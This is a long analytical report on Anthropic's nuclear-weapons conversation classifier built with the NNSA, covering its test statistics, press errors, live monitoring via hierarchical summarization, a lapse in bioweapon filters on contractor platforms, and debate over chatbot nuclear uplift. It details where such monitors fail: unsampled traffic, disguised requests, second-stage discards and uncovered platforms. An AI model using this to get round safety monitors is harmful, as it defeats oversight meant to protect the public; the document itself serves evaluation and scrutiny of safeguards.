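So about 73% of the prompts were concerning. Rounding in the published figures means that the share could be anywhere from 71% to 75%.

The counts must also be whole numbers. If the classifier missed 12 prompts, the percentages fit a test of about 312 to 320 prompts, of which 229 to 233 were concerning. Eleven misses would mean fewer than 300 prompts, and 13 would mean at least 338. CDO Magazine reported a test of 300 prompts, which cannot be exact because 11 errors would make the accuracy 96.3% and 12 would make it 96.0%.

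A test of 316 prompts fits all three percentages. The counts in this table are inferred from them and did not come from Anthropic.

| | Flagged as concerning | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Total | 219 | 97 | 316 |

The real test could have been smaller if Anthropic spread the 300 or so prompts over several rounds and published the results of only one. A round of 105 prompts would produce the same three percentages if 77 were concerning and the classifier missed 4 of those. In that case, the results would be less certain than the calculations for 316 prompts suggest.

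The 96% accuracy figure is not very informative because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. A filter that called every prompt concerning would have been right about 231 of the 316, or 73%. The real classifier did much better than that, but with the same error rates it would have scored 97.4% on a test in which half the prompts were concerning and 99.5% on one in which a tenth were. The detection rate and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix, because each is measured on only one type of prompt.

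### How the press misread the figures

The most serious press error reversed the meaning of the 5.2% figure. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected the story to say that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. *How US built new tool to stop AI from making nuclear weapons* (2025), an explainer from the Indian news site Firstpost, still says that the classifier wrongly classified 5.2% of queries "as dangerous". Some of its wording closely follows the Axios story, so it may have copied the mistake before Axios corrected it.

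The classifier missed about one in 19 of the concerning test prompts. A 5.2% false positive rate would instead mean that it flagged about one in 19 of the students, doctors and researchers who discussed nuclear subjects with Claude. The 96.2% accuracy that Anthropic reported also rules out Firstpost's version, because a classifier that was wrong about 5.2% of all queries would have been 94.8% accurate.

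Firstpost also wrote that the classifier could determine with almost 95% accuracy whether a person intended to cause harm. This confuses accuracy with the detection rate, and Anthropic did not test whether the classifier could detect intent. The synthetic prompts had no real users behind them whose intent could be judged, so the test could only measure how well the classifier sorted texts.

The classifier was right about 94.8% of the concerning prompts and all of the benign ones. *Morning Briefing* (2025), in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, reported 96% accuracy "within the categories", which matches neither figure. Anthropic described the classifier as a monitor and designed it to leave discussion of nuclear energy alone, but Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what it would block. Firstpost used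 a similar example.

### How much 316 prompts can show

The 94.8% is an exact result for the prompts in the test, but only an estimate of how the classifier would do on other prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to NIST, evaluators often report a single number without making clear which they mean.

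Anthropic wrote that its results suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". This claim covers conversations beyond those tested, so it needs a margin of error, which Anthropic did not give.

The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is to take the measured rate, p, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of prompts. The interval should contain the true rate in 95% of such tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

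Statisticians recommend the Wilson score interval, among other methods, because it is more reliable in small samples. For 219 detections out of 231, the interval is about 91% to 97%, so the classifier might miss about 3% to 9% of similar concerning prompts.

One person's conversations resemble one another, so whatever caused the classifier to miss the first may well cause it to miss the next. If each conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of being missed, the chance of missing two in a row would be about 0.3%, but the actual chance could be higher. The results therefore don't show that someone who returns several times is almost certain to be caught.

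### What zero false positives means

The usual formula fails completely for the benign prompts. With no errors, p and the standard error are both zero, which implies that the classifier will never flag a benign conversation. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a perfect score on a small test does not justify that certainty.

Under the rule of three, if no errors occur in n trials, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 85 benign prompts, this limit is 3/85, or about 3.5%.

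If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of all benign prompts, the chance that it gets 85 in a row right is (1 − p)^85. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts would therefore still have a 43% chance of a perfect score. At 3.5%, the chance falls to about 5%, the conventional point at which statisticians stop treating a rate as plausible. For n prompts, the chance falls to 5% when p multiplied by n is about 3, which is where the 3 comes from.

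The limit doesn't depend much on the exact reconstruction. With 12 misses, there could have been between 79 and 91 benign prompts, which puts the limit between 3.3% and 3.8%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 4.3% for 85 prompts.

The evidence is weaker still for any particular kind of harmless conversation. Anthropic named education, medicine and research. If it divided the 85 benign prompts equally among them, each had about 28, and a perfect score on 28 prompts is compatible with a false positive rate of about 10%. The test could therefore have been too small to reveal a real problem with, say, questions about medical isotopes. Anthropic later used a target of 0.1% when tuning the filters that block Claude's answers. To show that this classifier's rate was below that, it would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without an error.

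Only a little over a quarter of the test prompts were benign. Nearly all real nuclear conversations are benign, so even a low false positive rate could make most flags wrong. Anthropic did not explain why it included so few benign prompts. It may have wanted to cover as many of the NNSA's indicators as possible, which would require many concerning prompts.

### Variations on the same examples

All these ranges assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Anthropic generated its prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, so many of them were probably similar to each other. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably answer several questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

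Suppose, for illustration, that the NNSA supplied 20 concerning examples and Anthropic wrote about a dozen variations on each. The 12 misses could then all be variations on one example. The classifier would have detected 19 of the 20 ways of seeking help with a weapon and missed the other every time. The detection rate would still be about 95%, but it would be based on 20 independent cases instead of 231, and the 95% range would widen to 76–99%.

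Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many examples it started from and how the misses were distributed across subjects, without releasing any prompts. Twelve misses spread across many subjects would suggest random error. If they were all in one subject, the classifier might never flag someone asking about that subject.

### Easy cases and repeated tests

Synthetic prompts have known labels because their writers set out to make them concerning or benign, which also tends to make them easy to tell apart. Anthropic acknowledged this, writing that its test data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges". It is reasonable to start with clear examples, since a classifier that failed on them would be useless. But a score on them probably overstates how well the classifier would handle the cases where it is most needed, such as an engineer whose legitimate question touches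 on a sensitive process, or a would-be bomb-maker who asks only general questions.

The 12 misses are more worrying in this light because they were presumably clear examples too, though perhaps clear only to people. In its study of 22 language models, NIST found that the difficulty ratings a science test's writers gave its questions were only weakly related to which questions the models tended to get wrong. The nuclear classifier might likewise handle some subtle prompts well and fail on others that a specialist would find obvious.

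Another weakness is that Anthropic refined the classifier in response to the test results and then tested it again. Developers usually guard against misleading results by reserving a held-out set of prompts for the final measurement. Anthropic has not said that it did this.

How much this matters depends on what Anthropic changed between rounds. The simplest change would be to the threshold for flagging a prompt. Raising it until none of the 85 benign prompts was flagged could produce a result like this one, with zero false positives and 12 misses. If Anthropic did only that, the harm would be small. The threshold would sit just above the highest-scoring benign prompt, and a new benign prompt of the same kind would have, on average, a one in 86 chance of scoring higher. The false positive rate would then be about 1.2% rather than zero.

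Rewriting the rules to fix particular mistakes is more likely to inflate the score. If Anthropic tested the revised rules on the same prompts, the 94.8% detection rate and the zero false positives could both be too favourable, and nobody could correct them without knowing how much the prompts influenced the rules. If it wrote new prompts for each round, it largely avoided this problem.

### People who hide their purpose

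Anthropic has not published a test of the classifier against people who try to disguise what they want. This is the most important omission, because someone seriously seeking a weapon has good reason to sound like a student or a journalist. A detection rate measured on prompts that look concerning applies mainly to people who do not expect to be watched or do not care.

Anthropic had run such tests on the filters that block Claude's answers, having people spend many hours trying to get past them, and had published the results. A similar exercise for the nuclear classifier would have been harder to arrange, because the testers would have needed to know what a disguised request for weapons information looks like, and the best candidates work for the government. NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude itself in this way. They may have done the same with the classifier, but Anthropic's account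 mentions only the synthetic prompts.

It is also unclear whether the test covered long conversations, although Anthropic calls the prompts "exchanges" in the caption to its results chart. If most were single messages, the test gave little evidence of how well the classifier handles conversations that begin harmlessly and become worrying over many turns.

Finally, Anthropic did not compare the classifier with a simpler method, such as a keyword filter or Claude sorting the same prompts without the NNSA's list. A capable language model might sort clear examples quite well from general knowledge alone. If it scored 90%, the list would have added only a few points on this test, although it could matter more in difficult cases. The 94.8% result is therefore evidence that the classifier works on such prompts, but not that it needed the government's help to do so.

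By 2026 the US government was drafting advice on several of these points. NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claiming more than a test can support. It appeared five months after Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic could not have followed it, but the company had described its results as preliminary.

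### What the NNSA's validation adds

Anthropic wrote that the NNSA "validated that the classifier scores aligned with the expected labels". About 12 scores did not match their labels, so the agency presumably judged the overall agreement to be good enough. Anthropic did not say what standard the agency applied or whether the two sides had set one beforehand.

The NNSA's involvement makes the figures more credible. Anthropic's staff could have misunderstood one of the indicators and built the same mistake into both the classifier and the test labels, in which case the classifier would have scored well while being wrong about the danger. If NNSA specialists read the prompts and judged the labels, as FedScoop's account suggests, they had a good chance of noticing the mistake. An outside reader can therefore have some confidence that the prompts labeled concerning would concern an expert.

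Even with the NNSA's review, the sample size and the difficulty of the prompts limit what the test can show. The review was also less independent than the word "validated" may suggest, because the agency had supplied the indicators, the example prompts and the feedback that Anthropic used to improve the classifier. Anything missing from the agency's list of indicators was therefore probably missing from the test too.

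NIST has launched a programme of independent evaluations that use blind datasets, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The same approach could work for the nuclear classifier. NNSA staff who had not worked on it could write several hundred new prompts, including disguised ones and many more harmless ones. They could then run the prompts on a copy of the classifier inside a government facility. Because Anthropic would never see the prompts, they could draw on classified knowledge. NNSA would only have to publish how many prompts of each type it used and how many the classifier got wrong.

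## From August 2025: The classifier on real Claude traffic

Anthropic described the deployed classifier as "an experimental addition" to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". The company wrote that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic prompts, but that the classifier still performed well. Its public evidence consists of two episodes. It did not publish the percentage of traffic monitored, the number of conversations flagged, or how many of the flags were right.

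### False flags during a crisis

When events in the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic did not name the events, but it was probably referring to the Israeli and US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was running about two months before the announcement, probably soon after Anthropic received the NNSA's list.

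In the synthetic test, the classifier had flagged no benign prompts. Nuclear policy was one of the subjects the NNSA's list was meant to mark as harmless, but the classifier made errors on policy questions that were in the news. Someone following the crisis might have asked how enriched uranium must be for a bomb, or how long a country would need to make one. The benign test prompts probably included few questions like these.

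Such errors also cluster. When thousands of people ask similar questions in the same week, a classifier that misjudges one of those questions will misjudge many of the others. A false positive rate measured in a quiet month may therefore be far below the rate during a crisis.

Anthropic wrote that a later review step, hierarchical summarization, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic did not say how many conversations there were or how it confirmed that they were harmless.

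### Catching Anthropic's own testers

As an example of success, Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that its own red teamers were sending Claude during routine testing. The red teamers did not know the classifier was running.

This shows that the classifier worked in Anthropic's live systems as well as in a separate test. The testers did not know about the classifier, so they could not have chosen prompts to suit it, but they also did not try to evade it. Their prompts were meant to look concerning, much like the synthetic ones. Anthropic did not say how many of these prompts the classifier missed. It also described no case in which the classifier caught a real user seeking a weapon, which is unsurprising because such users are probably very rare.

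Missed conversations are much harder to count than false alarms. Staff can read the flagged conversations to see which are harmless, but any misses are among the unflagged ones. If 10 nuclear-related conversations in a million were concerning, a classifier that detected 94.8% of them would miss about one in every two million conversations. Staff would have almost no chance of finding it by reading a random sample. When Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic, it could have been judging by the flagged conversations, but it can have known very little about how many concerning ones the classifier missed.

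Anthropic could plant test prompts in live traffic, as the red teamers did by accident, and publish how many the classifier catches. This would be a practical way to measure misses.

### Monitoring and blocking

Semafor wrote that the classifier "can block" conversations, and Exchange Monitor wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning ones. Anthropic's comparison of the classifier to a spam filter may have encouraged this reading, but Anthropic mentioned only monitoring when it described the deployment.

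The two episodes fit that description. The false flags went to a later review, which would have been little help to a user whose answer the classifier had already blocked. The red teamers apparently did not notice a new filter, although they might have missed one if Claude was already refusing their requests. Blocking would also achieve little if the classifier ran on only a fraction of traffic, because a person could ask again.

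A monitor may correctly flag a conversation only after Claude has given the user the information. Anthropic can then only investigate and try to prevent further misuse. A blocking filter avoids that delay, but each false positive denies someone an answer.

Anthropic's biology filters show how much broad filtering can disrupt legitimate work. In 2026 the company released its Fable models, which are particularly strong in biology and cybersecurity, with deliberately broad filters that send many biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* therefore advises against using Fable for professional biology research. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice and retrained it to allow more harmless requests.

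Anthropic had already introduced blocking filters in May 2025, before it announced the nuclear classifier. It described the filters as covering nuclear weapons too, but wrote in a footnote to their announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, that the new measures were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic believed that biological weapons accounted for the vast majority of the risk. In August 2025, it may therefore have had a monitor for nuclear conversations but no filter that blocked them.

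That seems to have changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a month later. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* lists nuclear weapons among the subjects covered by filters that block messages. It does not mention the NNSA, so it is unclear whether the filters use the agency's indicators. The page advises users to avoid mistaken blocks by being careful with biological content, but gives no such advice about nuclear subjects.

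By late 2026, Anthropic's guidance for developers no longer named nuclear weapons as a category. *Refusals and fallback* lists four reasons a classifier might decline a request: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. A fifth category, "general harms", covers everything else that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, so a blocked nuclear request would presumably fall there. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, which do not include "general harms". This suggests that mistaken refusals are more common in that category, but it doesn't show that nuclear questions cause them.

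None of these documents mentions the NNSA classifier. Anthropic may still run it as a monitor, may have built the indicators into a blocking filter, or may have retired it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does not show which, because its weapons section covers only chemical and biological risks.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarization for a different problem, detecting misuse of a feature launched in October 2024 that let Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request does not show which, but hundreds of requests together might.

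In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how the method works:

1. A language model summarizes each interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's answer. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. The summary covers what the user seemed to want, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
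2. The system gathers these summaries, usually all from one user. They are short enough for a model to read hundreds at once.
3. The model writes an overall summary of how the person uses Claude and what harm might result. It cites typical interactions so that a reviewer can check its conclusions.
4. The model assigns a level of harm, using written definitions and examples. Anthropic uses these levels to choose which cases its staff should review.
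5. A member of the Safeguards team reads the overall summary. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.
6. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

Staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The overall summaries were harder to check because they contain more interpretation. Sumers and colleagues called them highly reliable but gave no figure.

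The method can also find harms that its designers did not list, because the model was instructed to report anything else that was clearly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. By February 2025 the team was extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, partly to help specialists review how people used Claude.

For nuclear flags, Anthropic wrote only that the method "reviews multiple flagged conversations together". Suppose a user asks how quickly Iran could produce material for a bomb, and the classifier flags the question. If the system groups flags by user, the model may also review the same person's questions about the latest air strikes and the chances of a ceasefire. If it groups them by subject, the model may review hundreds of similar questions from the same week. Either set of conversations would suggest that the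 question came from an interest in the news.

Anthropic seems to have used the method differently here. The computer-use system summarized activity whether or not a classifier had flagged it, so it could find what the classifiers missed. In Anthropic's account, the nuclear system summarizes conversations after they are flagged, so summarization can remove false alarms but cannot recover conversations the classifier missed.

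Anthropic has not described what it does with a nuclear flag that survives this review. The computer-use system suggests that a staff member reads the conversation and may ban the user. For serious misuse in general, Anthropic also shares information with the authorities "where appropriate", according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. It covers only the most notable and novel cases, and Anthropic might keep a nuclear case secret, so the lack of one in the report is weak evidence that there were none.

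### Ten concerning conversations in a million

Anthropic has not published the base rate, the share of nuclear conversations that are truly concerning. For illustration, suppose that 10 in a million are. Suppose also that the classifier detects 94.8% of them, as in the synthetic test, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

True flags: 10 × 0.948 ≈ 9

False flags: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take more than 800 hours.

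Suppose a second stage, such as hierarchical summarization, keeps 95% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones. About 9 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, so one in 12 would be correct. A reviewer could check them all in about nine hours.

The result depends heavily on the classifier's false positive rate. The synthetic test included too few benign prompts to rule out a rate as high as about 3.5%. Anthropic later tuned other filters to a rate of about 0.1%. The table shows the result at three rates, including these two, with the other assumptions unchanged.

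| False positive rate | False flags from the classifier | False flags after the second stage | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 350 | 3% |

The base rate matters just as much. If one conversation in a million were concerning, rather than ten in a million, and the false positive rate were 1%, only about one in 110 of the remaining flags would be correct.

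Anthropic has not published error rates for the second stage, and 99% may be too optimistic. News readers are probably among the easiest people to clear, because their other questions explain their interest. A nuclear engineer might ask Claude technical questions every day, and reading those questions together could make the engineer look more suspicious. Many of the false flags that reached a human reviewer would probably come from people like the engineer, and the reviewer might not know enough about weapons to clear them.

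The second stage can also discard real cases. In this example, the two stages together would detect about 90% of the concerning conversations, compared with 94.8% for the classifier alone, so the share missed would roughly double. A summary might leave out the one technical detail that mattered, especially if the model writing it could not recognize that detail as important. Because the second stage uses context to clear news readers, it might also clear someone with a convincing cover story. Anthropic would have trouble noticing such errors, since the second stage would discard only about one real case per two million conversations.

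This trade is still worthwhile if the alternative is 10,000 flags that nobody has time to read. But it works only for a monitor, because a classifier that blocked answers would block them for 10,000 people before the second stage began.

### What flags mean for privacy

A false flag can lead a model, and perhaps a person, to read a private conversation. In the example, a model would summarize about 10,000 harmless conversations and staff might read 100. Sumers and colleagues write that Anthropic restricts access to the summaries in the same way as to the original conversations.

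A flag can also change how long Anthropic keeps a conversation. Under rules from 2024, Anthropic could keep flagged prompts and answers from its consumer services for up to two years, and it kept the scores from its safety classifiers for seven. Its *Privacy Policy* also allows it to train its safety models on conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic could therefore use the Middle East conversations to train the classifier to recognize harmless questions about a crisis, without showing them to the NNSA, but it has not said whether it did.

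### Conversations the classifier does not see

These calculations cover only the traffic that the classifier checks. If Anthropic checked 10% of conversations, the classifier could detect at most 10% of the concerning ones, however accurate it was.

The chance of noticing a particular person also depends on how Anthropic chooses the sample. If it samples 10% of conversations at random, someone who has 20 conversations about a weapon has an 88% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.9^20). If it samples 10% of users and checks all their conversations, that chance is only 10%. Anthropic has not disclosed its sampling method, or whether the sample includes customers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud services.

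A company may also be wrong about what its filters cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The article does not mention the nuclear classifier.

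The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so no record reached reviewers. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with Claude, and many of the vendors that supplied them did not screen well enough to exclude even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, from February 2026.

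Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the workers had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read those 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist. Outsiders cannot check whether the nuclear classifier has a similar gap, because Anthropic has not published what the classifier is supposed to cover.

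Anthropic could investigate the gap only because it still had the transcripts. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store their conversations. In June 2026 the company stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping conversations with them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for reasons such as an automated flag, and the system logs each time they do.

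Businesses objected, and less than three months later Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible organisations can again use Fable without having their conversations stored. A classifier can check such a conversation as it happens, but hierarchical summarization requires earlier conversations, or at least summaries of them, for comparison. OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

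## From October 2025: The dispute over whether chatbots add to nuclear danger

Monitoring nuclear conversations takes reviewers' time and reduces some users' privacy. This monitoring is easiest to justify if a chatbot could bring someone closer to a nuclear weapon, and experts disagree about whether one could. The disagreement became public in October 2025, when Gault (2025) asked two outside experts about the classifier for a WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

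Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as "security theater". As the AI Now Institute summarizes her argument, a language model's abilities depend on its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Weak answers from such a model would show that it lacked the knowledge, not that the NNSA's testers had asked the right questions, so she thinks risk indicators based on those results would be inadequate. She also told WIRED that the science does not support the idea that nuclear abilities will emerge in a model without further training, and that language models can fail at basic mathematics.

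Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was less dismissive. He was not very worried about the models of 2025, but thought it prudent to prepare because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He wanted Anthropic to explain its risk model, meaning who might do what with Claude's help. He also noted that, because of the secrecy, outsiders have to trust whoever decides what the classifier looks for.

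Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building safeguards before the risks arrive. It had given a similar reason in its announcement, that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge.

### What weak answers would show

Khlaaf is right about the logic of the tests. If Claude's answers to a hundred questions are poor, the model may contain no dangerous information, or the testers may have missed the subjects on which it does. Laboratory scientists handle this with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. The NNSA could train an experimental model on classified documents inside a secret facility and check whether the agency's questions drew out the information. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has said it tried this.

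However, nobody outside the project knows whether Claude's answers were weak, because the results are unpublished. Khlaaf's argument is also less damaging to the indicators than to the tests. The indicators describe what people ask, and the NNSA knew what a weapons programme needs long before it tested Claude. A request for help smuggling nuclear material across a border is worrying even if Claude's answer is useless.

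So the classifier could help Anthropic notice dangerous people even if Claude had no dangerous information to give them. But its main purpose would then be surveillance rather than making Claude safer, which is harder to justify to the users whose conversations it scans.

### Three ways a chatbot could help

A chatbot could help a bomb-maker by repeating secrets from its training data, assembling scattered public information, or working out unpublished results. Khlaaf's argument is strong against the first possibility but much weaker against the other two.

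A model can't repeat a secret that wasn't in its training data. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to their June 2026 system card. Nothing Anthropic or the NNSA has published suggests that the data included classified documents. But some secrets may have reached the internet by accident, and officials who recognize one there are not allowed to confirm it, so Anthropic can't be sure that its training data contains none. A model could make secrets that are already online easier to find.

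Assembling public information requires no secrets, and John Aristotle Phillips had done it as a student in 1976. Stephenson told WIRED that he could imagine AI helping by drawing together many physics papers and publications on nuclear weapons. Khlaaf's principle that a model is only as good as its training data still holds, but that data includes decades of published physics and engineering.

Her doubts about emergent abilities apply to the third route, reasoning to new results. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, take the opposite view. They argue that developers have commercial reasons to make general-purpose models good at mathematics, coding and science, and that a model built for office work or drug discovery acquires skills useful for weapons design even if no developer intends this or trains it on nuclear weapons. They base this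 argument on the general progress of AI and did not test a model on weapons work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence that designing a nuclear bomb does not require secret information comes from an experiment in the 1960s. The US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design to design a nuclear bomb using only public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, because it wanted to know how hard the task would be for the next country that tried. In about three years the physicists produced a design that experts considered credible.

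The experiment undermines the claim that a model trained only on public data must be harmless, because a model that could do what those physicists did would be dangerous.

It also suggests that design knowledge was not the main obstacle. A few people could acquire enough of it sixty years ago, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A chatbot that shortened the work from three years to three months would not remove the obstacle that stopped most countries.

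The physicists had advantages that most people lack. They had doctorates and worked on the problem as a job. They could describe an experiment on paper and have the laboratory's specialists tell them what the result would have been. A chatbot might replace some of the training, but it could not predict experimental results as reliably, because the specialists had data from real weapons tests. The physicists also never had to obtain nuclear material or build anything.

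### The material is harder to get than the design

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it usually takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites can detect. Allison and Herzog say international monitoring has succeeded since the Cold War because the material is hard to produce and the facilities are visible. A terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal or buy the material.

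An invented example shows how much this limits a chatbot's effect. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 20% chance of making a working weapon. Suppose a chatbot raises the second chance to 40%.

Without the chatbot: 0.001 × 0.2 = 1 in 5,000

With the chatbot: 0.001 × 0.4 = 1 in 2,500

The chatbot doubles the group's chance of success, from 1 in 5,000 to 2 in 5,000. One can call this increase small because the material is scarce, or serious because a city could be destroyed. For a government that already had the material, the same help would raise the chance of success from 20% to 40%.

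Allison and Herzog point out that the help would also come at a stage that is hard to monitor, because a state can turn material into a weapon in small laboratories much harder to detect than the plants that make the material. They expect AI to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. They also think AI could help produce the material itself, which would weaken the constraint that has mattered most.

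Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic view from Montgomery (2025), who suggests that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They answer that general-purpose AI is different because many people already use it in civilian work. That makes it easier for a state to find skilled users, but those users would still need equipment, material and a functioning organisation.

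Allison and Herzog say the ability to detect a hidden weapons programme is clearly ahead of the ability to hide one today, but could lose that lead. To study how the balance might change, they give detection a score of 50 and hiding a score of 20. In their simulation, AI raises the hiding score smoothly, while governments raise the detection score in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. The scores are their own assumptions, and they present the model as a way to think through policies, not as a forecast.

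Their article is mostly about states. Anthropic's classifier is unlikely to stop a determined state, which could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The classifier is best placed to detect individuals and small groups, who are also the least likely to obtain fissile material.

### Dirty bombs are a different case

A dirty bomb uses conventional explosives to spread radioactive material. It requires far less expertise than a nuclear weapon and doesn't need fissile material, because other radioactive sources are used in hospitals and industry. It would also usually do far less damage. The explosion might kill more people than the radiation, although contamination could close part of a city and be very expensive to clean up.

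The strongest reasons for doubting that chatbots add to nuclear danger therefore apply less to dirty bombs. Khlaaf's point about secrets hardly applies, because a dirty bomb does not depend on secret weapons designs, and the scarcity of fissile material does not apply at all. But a simpler device also leaves less for a chatbot to explain, so the uplift might be small.

Developers often treat nuclear and radiological risks as one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI safety laws, discusses "nuclear and radiological threats" together, but the obstacles it lists, such as classified expertise and access to fissile material, apply mostly to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, distinguishes the two. The criterion for a nuclear threat is whether a model could enable or significantly accelerate development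 or access, while the criterion for a radiological threat is only whether a model could meaningfully enable someone to create one.

Whether a dirty bomb counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which most dirty bombs would probably not cause. The Frontier Governance Framework counts incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and cleaning up a city centre could cost more than that.

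Exchange Monitor mentioned dirty bombs in its report on Anthropic's classifier. The indicators are not public, so it is unclear whether the list covers them.

### Little published evidence on nuclear uplift

Developers have published much less about nuclear uplift than about biological uplift. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test it for catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The system card's summary of their work gives no nuclear findings. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 has long sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons.

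OpenAI published one of the few tests with outside nuclear specialists. For the 2024 system card of its o1 model, OpenAI had nine experts in radiological and nuclear topics question a version that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help someone develop radiological or nuclear weapons, but noted that it could not assess some of the steps involved because it had used no classified information. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than o1, so this result is weak evidence about them.

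In April 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a "research category" rather than one of the risks it measures with each major release. To be measured with each release, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria nuclear risk failed. It was probably measurability, because OpenAI later wrote in its framework that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". That later framework also has a scale for CBRN risk, but its two higher levels mention only biological and chemical threats, so a model could become much more useful to a nuclear bomb-maker without moving up the scale.

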